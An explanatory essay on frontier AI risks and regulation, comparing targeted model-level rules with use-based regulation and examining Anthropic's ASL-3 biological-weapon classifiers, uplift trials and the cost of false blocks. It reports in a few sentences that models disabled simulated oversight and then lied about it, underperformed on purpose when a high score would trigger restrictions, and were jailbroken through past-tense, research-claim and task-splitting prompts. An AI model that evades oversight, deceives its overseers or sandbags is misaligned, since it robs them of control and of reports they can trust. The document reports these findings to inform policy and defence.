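# Safety risks from frontier AI and the case for targeted, rapid safety measures

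## What frontier AI is and why safety concern centres on it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate other programs, whereas a narrow one does a single job, such as recommending videos. Many governments, researchers and AI companies think the most capable models pose dangers that weaker ones do not. They want rules for those models soon, but narrow enough to leave ordinary use alone. Others think the model is the wrong thing to regulate.

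Few organisations can build a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Rules for frontier developers therefore apply to only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese.

### Where the frontier begins

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park in England that November, describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrow systems that have comparably harmful abilities. The test for general-purpose models compares them with their contemporaries and doesn't require anyone to show that they are dangerous. The word "today's" is ambiguous, which is acceptable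 in a declaration but probably not in a statute. If it means November 2023, many models have since met the standard, including some that anyone can download. If it means the present day, whenever that is, only the current leading models count.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines frontier AI by its potential danger. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper applies the term to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, if they could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control through deception. Because the definition covers models that could have such abilities, precautions can begin before anyone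 knows whether a model has them.

Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models, even lethal ones, from their definition of frontier AI. Someone who builds a program to design toxic molecules intends the harm or at least foresees it, so ordinary law can apply to that person more easily. Their definition is hard to apply because it requires deciding which models "could" be dangerous, and they admitted that it was not precise enough for regulators.

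They suggested focusing on models that advance the state of the art as a practical stand-in, and identifying those at first by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (the idea behind the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act). Regulators could also measure distance from the state of the art directly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one scale, and Bengio and colleagues used it to estimate how far the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, trail the best closed ones. A regulator could cover every model within a set distance of the leader, and the list would stay short and update automatically. But a model does not become safer because a better one comes out. If it could help someone make a pathogen in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when a distance rule may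 no longer cover it but a definition based on danger would.

### Four dangers

Software that finds weaknesses in programs helps both the people who repair them and the people who break in. Bengio and colleagues report that in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions. At the end of that year nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. That was before July 2026, when swarms of OpenAI's agents, systems that act over many steps with little supervision, hacked into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) counts this episode among the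 causes of public alarm.

The dispute over biological weapons is about uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available tools. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, which requires practical knowledge that people usually gain in the lab. It is harder to establish whether this ability would help someone make an actual weapon, because laws and treaties restrict direct experiments. Researchers use harmless proxy tasks instead. Bengio and colleagues describe one recent study in which a model without safeguards helped participants substantially more than the internet alone. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they used small samples and weaker models. Obtaining materials and equipment remains an obstacle, and experts disagree about how large it is.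 Barrett cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described attempts by criminals and state-sponsored groups to design bombs and pathogens with its models.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would require systems to have the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity, such as access to cloud infrastructure. The tendency could come from misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. In laboratory tests, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. Bengio and colleagues judge that the systems of late 2025 could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because they failed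 on long tasks. Expert opinion ranges from finding human extinction plausible to thinking that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem.

Another danger is AI that speeds up AI research. Its extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This injures nobody by itself, but it would leave everyone less time to prepare for the other dangers. Much of it would also happen out of public view, because the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see rapid progress on research tasks with easily checked answers and a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that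 frontier agents produced. These rejections are only weak evidence about the pace of AI research, because agents can speed up a laboratory well before they can write an acceptable paper alone.

### Why single these models out?

Anderljung and colleagues based their case for separate rules on three claims: dangerous abilities appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once people have access to it, and capabilities spread. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues assembled evidence relevant to each claim.

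Researchers can predict a model's average performance fairly well, because its error rate on the training objective tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power. Particular skills improve less regularly. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, which several models acquired rather suddenly as they grew, though other researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. Models can also gain abilities after release, when customers retrain them on their own data or connect them to a search engine. Users also discovered that asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the answers. Nobody can test in advance for everything that a general model might do, so a rule that applied only after danger was proven would tend to take effect when the model was already in use.

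The newer evidence supports a slightly different version of this claim. Capabilities still sometimes emerge unpredictably, but Bengio and colleagues report more evidence that they are hard to measure. Outside testers with better supporting software reportedly got some models to show more hacking ability than pre-release tests had found. Models now often distinguish a test from real use, and in some experiments they scored below their usual level when the prompt stated that a high score would trigger restrictions. On the other hand, benchmark results often overstate how useful a model is in practice. The length of task that agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the general direction of progress looks fairly predictable, even though it is hard to tell what any particular model can already do. That may be enough for the argument, because a regulator who cannot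 tell whether a model is dangerous faces the same decision however the model gained its abilities.

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse, theft or loss of control less likely. To reduce misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts or answers and flag or block the dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that such measures would hold, because users kept finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the training to refuse. Misuse is also hard to detect because developers see only the text, and the same persuasive paragraph can serve an advertiser or a propagandist.

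Attacks on safeguards have since become harder, but they still succeed at a high rate. Bengio and colleagues describe researchers bypassing safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense, claiming a research purpose, or splitting a task into steps that look harmless. Several layers of safeguards work better than one. The claim therefore still holds, but it is awkward for advocates of model regulation, because safeguards that can be bypassed are also a good reason to put the main defences elsewhere.

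Training a model is enormously expensive but running it is comparatively cheap, so far more people can misuse a dangerous model than can build one. A model can spread if its developer publishes the parameters, a competitor reproduces it, or someone steals it. Meta let researchers apply for access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several public websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a stronger model.

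Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models lead the best open-weight ones by less than a year. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot recall the parameters, and users can remove its safeguards by further training. As of December 2025, nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of a model's parameters, and developers can make harmful retraining much harder by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Even so, a safeguard on the leading closed model seems to provide at most a year of protection before someone can get similar general ability without it.

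Anderljung and colleagues therefore concluded that rules for particular sectors are valuable but would miss some of the worst cases. A regulator that can supervise a hospital's use of AI has much less control over a terrorist using the same model. They proposed safety standards for developers, reporting to regulators, and enforcement, possibly including licensing, but warned that overregulation could stifle innovation.

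### What "targeted" and "rapid" mean

In *The case for targeted regulation*, published in October 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called on governments to act within eighteen months.

"Targeted" meant that the burden should depend on what a model can do. A developer sets capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability, and commits in advance to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. For example, if a model could substantially help a novice develop a biological weapon, the developer must protect it better against theft and misuse. Models that a quick test shows to be below the thresholds face no further delay. Anthropic had run such a scheme since September 2023 under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It is an example of a safety framework, a developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. Bengio and colleagues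 count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

Anthropic wanted the law to make companies publish these frameworks, along with risk evaluations of each new generation of models, and to include some way of checking that the statements were true. Since a company could comply by announcing very weak safeguards, Anthropic also wanted the law to reward good ones, though it was unsure how. Above all, it wanted rules that were simple and "as surgical as possible". Its reasons were partly political, since efforts to prevent catastrophe would suffer if people came to associate them with pointless paperwork.

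An if-then rule never takes effect if its test misses the ability it is meant to detect. Tests can also be inconclusive. In 2025, several developers could not establish whether their new models would meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, so they released the models with additional safeguards. In effect, the condition changed from "if the model is dangerous" to "if we cannot rule out that it is". This is more cautious, and it means that developers and their legitimate users must accept safeguards that may be unnecessary.

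"Rapid" meant having rules in place before the danger was obvious. Anthropic conceded that uplift over existing software and internet tools was still relatively small in 2024, and based its case on the trend. On SWE-bench, a test made of real programming problems, the best result it cited had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year. On the hardest questions of GPQA, a science test, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, against 81.2% for human experts. The company also warned that delay might lead to hasty, badly designed rules. There is a reasonable argument for waiting, since early action can entrench measures that do not work, but late action can leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". They also observe that major laws usually take years while the best models improve from month to month, which makes waiting look like the worse mistake, at least for rules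 that are easy to revise.

Anthropic's eighteen-month window ended in April 2026. By then the European Union had its AI Act and a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, South Korea had a framework law on AI, and California's SB 53 had set transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incidents. The US federal government, from which Anthropic had most wanted legislation, had yet to take concrete action even on transparency, according to *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

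### The case for regulating uses instead

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the main alternative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology that will spread through society at the pace of human institutions, and they think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use it.

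Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument is that a model lacks the context to tell whether a request is part of an attack. An attacker who wants to deceive a company's employee might scan social media, pick a target, write a convincing email and then use the stolen password. None of these tasks is malicious by itself. The harm comes from combining them, which happens only in the attacker's own program, so a model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Controls on the model will therefore either block legitimate work or fail against a determined adversary. Narayanan and Kapoor compare designing such controls to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The defences that stop fraudulent email are filtering, browser protection, secure operating systems and staff training. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to control dangerous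 materials and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

They also ask what AI adds to existing tools. Information about biological weapons is widely available online, so in their view bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and defences against it work whether or not the attacker used a chatbot. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about hacking. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a superhuman scale. Defenders adopted the same tools and had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but encryption later became the basis of online banking.

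A further objection is that limits on access are brittle. To the extent that nuclear controls work, they do so because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to do without. AI has no such bottleneck, since the techniques are well known and adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models next, and perhaps after that the movement of researchers. If everyone came to depend on a few approved models, a single flaw would expose everyone. When a leak or a cheaper training method eventually defeated the restriction, a society that had relied on it would have few other protections.

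Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary by orders of magnitude because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and further research could show this. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It should prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

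Their top policy priority is resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. This means paying for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, rewarding people who report software flaws, protecting whistleblowers and building early-warning systems. They also support some duties on developers, such as transparency requirements and the reporting of adverse events.

Other critics complain that the debate is too narrow. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes the federal rush to regulate frontier AI as a series of quick fixes on top of markets that Congress never regulated, such as cloud computing, search and data brokerage. Barrett regards the chief executives' talk of catastrophe as misdirection. It is fair to question the executives' motives, but the concern does not depend on them, because the governments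 at Bletchley and the independent experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* took the same risks seriously.

### Replies

Anthropic argues that it makes more sense to set requirements for the underlying model than to list and regulate every possible use, because a general-purpose product has no single use. The same chatbot writes code, summarises documents and could in principle help with a weapon. Anthropic grants that use may be a better guide where a business builds a model into its own product, but most such products still let customers interact with the model, and so in principle ask it for anything. Developers are also easier to find and supervise than users, because a frontier model needs hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

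This seems right about chatbots, but it does not answer the phishing example. A developer can test whether its model gives expert help with a pathogen, but it cannot know what every email is for. Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to warn against making developers responsible for contexts they never see. The case for model-level rules is therefore much stronger for a few rare and catastrophic abilities than for everyday fraud, which is roughly where Anthropic drew the boundary.

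The argument that "it is all on the internet" is weaker than it used to be. Earlier studies found that models added little to a search engine, but one study has now found substantial help, and a model has outperformed most specialists at laboratory troubleshooting. Bengio and colleagues warn that if officials judge each release only by how much risk it adds to what is already available, a series of small increases can add up to a large one that nobody approved.

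Hardly anyone opposes resilience, but building it quickly is difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt new software, that poorly defended hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that the US government is bad at the kind of coordinated work that resilience needs. They allow that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They also place voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures, because it could give defenders time to prepare. They consider Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, important but insufficient. Both camps therefore see value in a head start of a few months if somebody uses it to fix weaknesses, but they remain far apart on whether a government should be able to forbid a release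 or restrict open-weight models.

They differ more deeply over misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly misaligned system to fail in low-stakes work, long before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions, and they treat deception as an engineering problem that AI will help to solve. The finding that models can distinguish tests from real use counts against the expectation of early failure, because low-stakes work is an informative trial only if the system behaves similarly afterwards.

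The pace could also change. The journalist Derek Thompson admires the "normal technology" essay and accepts much of its economics, but asks what follows if it is wrong. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he thinks that abilities which surprise even a model's developers set AI apart from earlier technologies and justify stronger government powers. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project go further in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicting that recursive self-improvement would begin within two to ten years and produce systems to which the supposed limits no longer applied. If they are right, defences that take a decade to build will come too late, and the months gained by a restriction will matter much more. Kapoor and colleagues still expect human institutions to set the speed of change, but they plan to repeat their open-ended research trials regularly as an early warning in case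 they are mistaken.

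## Filters against help with biological weapons: Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the strictest safeguards it had yet applied to a model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires these safeguards for any model that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had this ability but could not rule it out.

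The decision was voluntary, applied to one developer, and took effect with the release. The new filters covered only biological weapons at first. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, kept the lighter ASL-2 protections, which rely mainly on training the model to refuse harmful requests.

### How close the model came to the threshold

Anthropic uses two kinds of test. A "rule-out" test is one that any dangerous model should pass, so a model that fails it is safely below the threshold. A "rule-in" test is harder, often involves human volunteers, and is meant to show that a model has the ability. Anthropic tried to rule out the danger for Opus 4 and failed.

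The most direct evidence was an uplift trial described in Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which was 2.53 times the internet group's score. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

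Anthropic had concluded from its own analysis that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result in the trial was below the lower threshold, but the company judged it too close to rely on, which seems right given how few people took part. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have meant an uplift of almost 2.9 times.

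Other tests gave similar results. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks that it carried out as an agent. A score below 50% would have ruled out the danger, and one above 80% counted towards ruling it in. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and reported substantially higher risk at some stages of developing a weapon, but also found that the model made errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. Anthropic was confident only that Opus 4 fell short of the next level, which concerned help to state weapons programmes.

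### What ASL-3 consists of

Anthropic's advisers thought that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making a weapon takes many difficult steps, and failing at any one can end the project. Anthropic therefore designed the safeguards mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's defences on nearly every question in a subject. It did not seriously try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

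The main defence is a pair of classifiers, built using a method that *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) had described that January. Anthropic's staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The model may explain school chemistry, for example, but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generates many sample prompts and answers for each category, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. For Opus 4, Anthropic added a middle category to the constitution for work that could be legitimate but resembles weapons work, which covers most of the difficult cases.

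Slower classifiers review traffic afterwards, when they can be more thorough because nobody is waiting for an answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that the company pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for others. Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can train a new classifier within an hour and test it in another hour or two, though deploying it may take days. The company expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available for at most one day in every five to ten. Someone who needs one answer would still have plenty of openings, far more than someone who needs steady help for two months.

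A thief who stole the model could run it without the filters, so ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. An employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. The files are so large that this limit gives the security team time to notice a theft. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or in closely related roles.

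These controls target criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and less focused state hacking, but not a government that singles out the company. The policy's reasoning is that such a government would gain little from the model, which is plausible for biological weapons. The policy also covers employees, but a footnote limits this to those without access to the systems that process the weights. That limit is harder to defend, because an employee with such access is better placed to copy a model than most criminals are.

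Some people, such as vaccine researchers, have good reasons to ask questions that the classifiers block. Anthropic exempts them from particular filters after checking by hand that their organisation is genuine, protects its accounts properly and has followed the usage rules. It continues to monitor exempt accounts and can switch the filters back on.

### Do models help novices?

The value of these filters depends on how much a model without safeguards would help. The most demanding public test so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research group Active Site randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind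 and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. In 39 sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the virus they tried to make was harmless.

The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times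 as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures even where they did not finish, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

The trial may have missed a real benefit from using models. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does make a very large effect unlikely for novices at the laboratory bench using the models of mid-2025. In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), one of the trial's authors recalls that it was needed because, despite o3's high score on virology troubleshooting, nobody knew whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work.

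The effect is much larger on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This finding is poor evidence about the ASL-3 filters, however, because Opus 4 came out halfway through the study and only 11% of participants used it.

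The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, found a similarly large effect. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory, so the finding is more worrying than a high score on a written exam.

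Yet the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither a new model, Beam, nor an existing one, Kimi K3, gives a novice material help. In the developer's trial, from November 2026, novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from one of the two models. The trial does not support so strong a conclusion, because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, as the report notes, and a comparison between two models cannot show how much either helps beyond a search engine.

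Anthropic no longer treats the question as open for its own best models. By 2026 it had renamed its thresholds, and "CB-1" now means that a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of its most capable models, has reached that threshold, and it offers direct access to the model only to vetted people and organisations.

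### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the participants had to do. Some tasks called for a plan or multiple-choice answers and others for a flask of living cells, and models are best at producing text. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a paragraph. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and the novices could not tell. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, likewise concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

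The user's skill matters as well. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory trial, heavier users did no better than light ones. The same review article suggests that people with university-level training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask sharper questions and spot bad answers. Neither trial provides much evidence about such people, although they seem more likely to attempt a weapon than the novices recruited for these studies.

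Test scores have almost stopped being informative. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this area, well above the scores of human experts. When nearly every new model gets nearly everything right, the scores cannot distinguish a model that would help an attacker from one that would not.

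The studies also measure uplift from different starting points. Anthropic compares its models with the tools that existed in 2023, while the Beam trial compared a new model with a rival that people could already use. The second approach helps a developer see what its own release would change, but it can let small increases build up, as Bengio and colleagues warned.

Allowing for all this, the numbers conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's 2.53 for planning lies just inside the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks. A reasonable reading is that the models of 2025 gave novices a lot of help with planning and modest help with laboratory work, which remained the main obstacle. It is uncertain how long that will last. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, because newer systems have specialised biological training and connect to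 tools that automate parts of the work.

### What the filters achieve and what they cost

The published figures on Anthropic's classifiers come from several versions. The table lists each version separately because it is easy to combine the security figures for one with the convenience figures for another.

| Version | Traffic refused | Added computing cost | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
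| Prototype, Sharma and colleagues | About 44% | Not comparable | No universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours of human attempts |
| Improved version, Sharma and colleagues | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% | Automated attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, against 86% without classifiers |
| 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% of queries | About 1% | One serious weakness in about 198,000 human attempts |

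People attacked the prototype, which no company could have sold because it refused nearly half of all ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version and tested it with automated attacks on questions about chemical weapons. The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. When Anthropic later opened a similar system to public challenge, 339 people got past the filters on an opening question, but only four got through all eight questions. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, those four needed 50 hours on average, and the answers they got were usually less detailed than an unprotected model's.

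Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested its new biology filters on questions from its own uplift trial, and the filters blocked every one. It also tried a range of known jailbreaks, which are easier to prepare for than new ones, on 25 harmful questions, and the filters blocked 99.7% of the attempts.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the system needs. A simple check now monitors signals inside the model while it writes, which adds almost no computation, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier that considers the question and answer together. The simple check can be set to flag conversations readily because the classifier reviews them before any are refused. People spent over 1,700 hours attacking the system and found no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, though skilled attackers outside the bounty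 programme did find universal jailbreaks in an earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the new refusal rate as an 87% drop, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points of the 2025 research system. Cunningham and colleagues also report 0.073% for the previous generation on production traffic, which would make the drop about a third. The fall in computing cost is the bigger achievement, and it may matter more for adoption, because a competitor that has to spend 24% more on every answer has a strong reason not to use the classifiers.

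### Fifty thousand wrong blocks

Even a tiny error rate produces many wrongful blocks when almost all conversations are harmless. In an illustrative case with invented traffic, people hold 100 million conversations with a model, and 100 of them are malicious. The filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless conversations, or about 50,000, and catches 95% of the malicious ones, or 95. That is more than 500 wrongful blocks for each malicious conversation caught.

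So a person whose conversation the filter stops is innocent more than 99.8% of the time. That is tolerable if the only consequence is a refused answer, but it would not be if the company closed accounts or called the police because of a single flag. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would stop four more malicious conversations, while halving the error rate would spare 25,000 people.

A company can reduce the errors by filtering a narrower subject. Suppose half of the wrongful blocks come from a branch of biology that only two of the 100 attackers need. If the company stops filtering that branch, wrongful blocks fall to 25,000 and catches fall from 95 to about 93. ASL-3 has a narrow scope for this reason, and the approach works as long as the company has guessed correctly which routes to a weapon matter. Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against weapons it did not have in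 mind.

Suppose vetting exempts all established laboratories from the filter, and they account for 30,000 of the 50,000 wrongful blocks. Wrongful blocks fall to 20,000, and the company still catches 95 attackers unless one of them gets hold of an exempt account. That attacker would probably be among the people a model could help most, because exemptions go to trained biologists with equipment. Vetting also favours institutions that can prove who they are, so a student or an independent researcher is likely to remain subject to the filter.

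Real errors are just as uneven. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to block newly discovered jailbreaks, successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but wrongful blocks on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions are harder than most of what biologists ask, and the classifier was experimental. Still, the rate for people who study viruses could be much higher than the 0.05% average across all users. That average is also measured per query, and a long conversation contains many queries, so the share of conversations that run into a block will be higher.

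The case for accepting 50,000 refusals to get 95 catches rests on the small chance that one of the people caught would have succeeded in making a weapon, and on the number of deaths that might have followed. Most of them would have failed anyway, but a refusal usually takes up only a few minutes of someone's time. For an engineered pandemic, the trade looks clearly favourable even at very low odds. So many refusals would be much harder to justify for ordinary fraud.

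Attackers can rephrase a blocked request and try again, so a filter with a 95% catch rate may not stop 95% of attackers. But they also need many answers. In a deliberately simple model by Sharma and colleagues, a project consists of independent steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step project is then 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and partial answers can be useful, so the figure gives only a rough idea of why a filter that misses some requests can still be useful.

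### Thresholds that a company sets for itself

Other large developers have similar frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes "High" from "Critical" capability, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also filters with a first check that takes little compute, followed by one that takes more, but its first check screens for sensitive topics such as biology, whereas Anthropic's screens for signs of an attack.

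Developers have differed more in the evidence they collect. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had not. A threshold defined by how much a model helps people is difficult to apply without measuring that help.

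Anthropic concedes in its policy that a model may be unable to meet the ASL-3 standard once its weights are public. Open-weight models follow closed ones so closely that by the middle of 2026 people could probably download a model with roughly the general ability of Opus 4 and none of its filters.

All these frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and critics have stressed that a company can rewrite commitments it wrote itself. A post published on the day Opus 4 came out, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, noted that the United States had no binding rules for frontier AI. Some jurisdictions now require developers to publish their frameworks, but the company still sets most of the thresholds.

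The Opus 4 decision counts against the cynical view. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards even though the result of its main trial was below its own limit and the safeguards cost money and annoyed some customers. But it kept some discretion. The policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse, which Anthropic interpreted as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely attacks. It acknowledged that one could read this phrase as requiring more. It also reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

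The change to the next threshold is more troubling. In 2025 Anthropic's preliminary definition of the level above ASL-3 covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme by designing new weapons, speeding up existing processes or drastically lowering technical barriers. Its replacement, "CB-2", covers models that can in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but added that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

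Under the 2025 wording, that last finding would have made it very hard to rule out the higher level. There may be a good scientific reason for the change. If scarce expertise is what prevents novel weapons, a threshold should measure it. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model favoured needlessly complicated designs and could not reliably tell workable ideas from unworkable ones, failings that an expert would not have. But the standard of proof seems to have changed as well. Doubt was enough to trigger stronger safeguards for Opus 4, whereas Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and released Claude Fable 5.1, the related model for general customers, with the biological safeguards it was already using.

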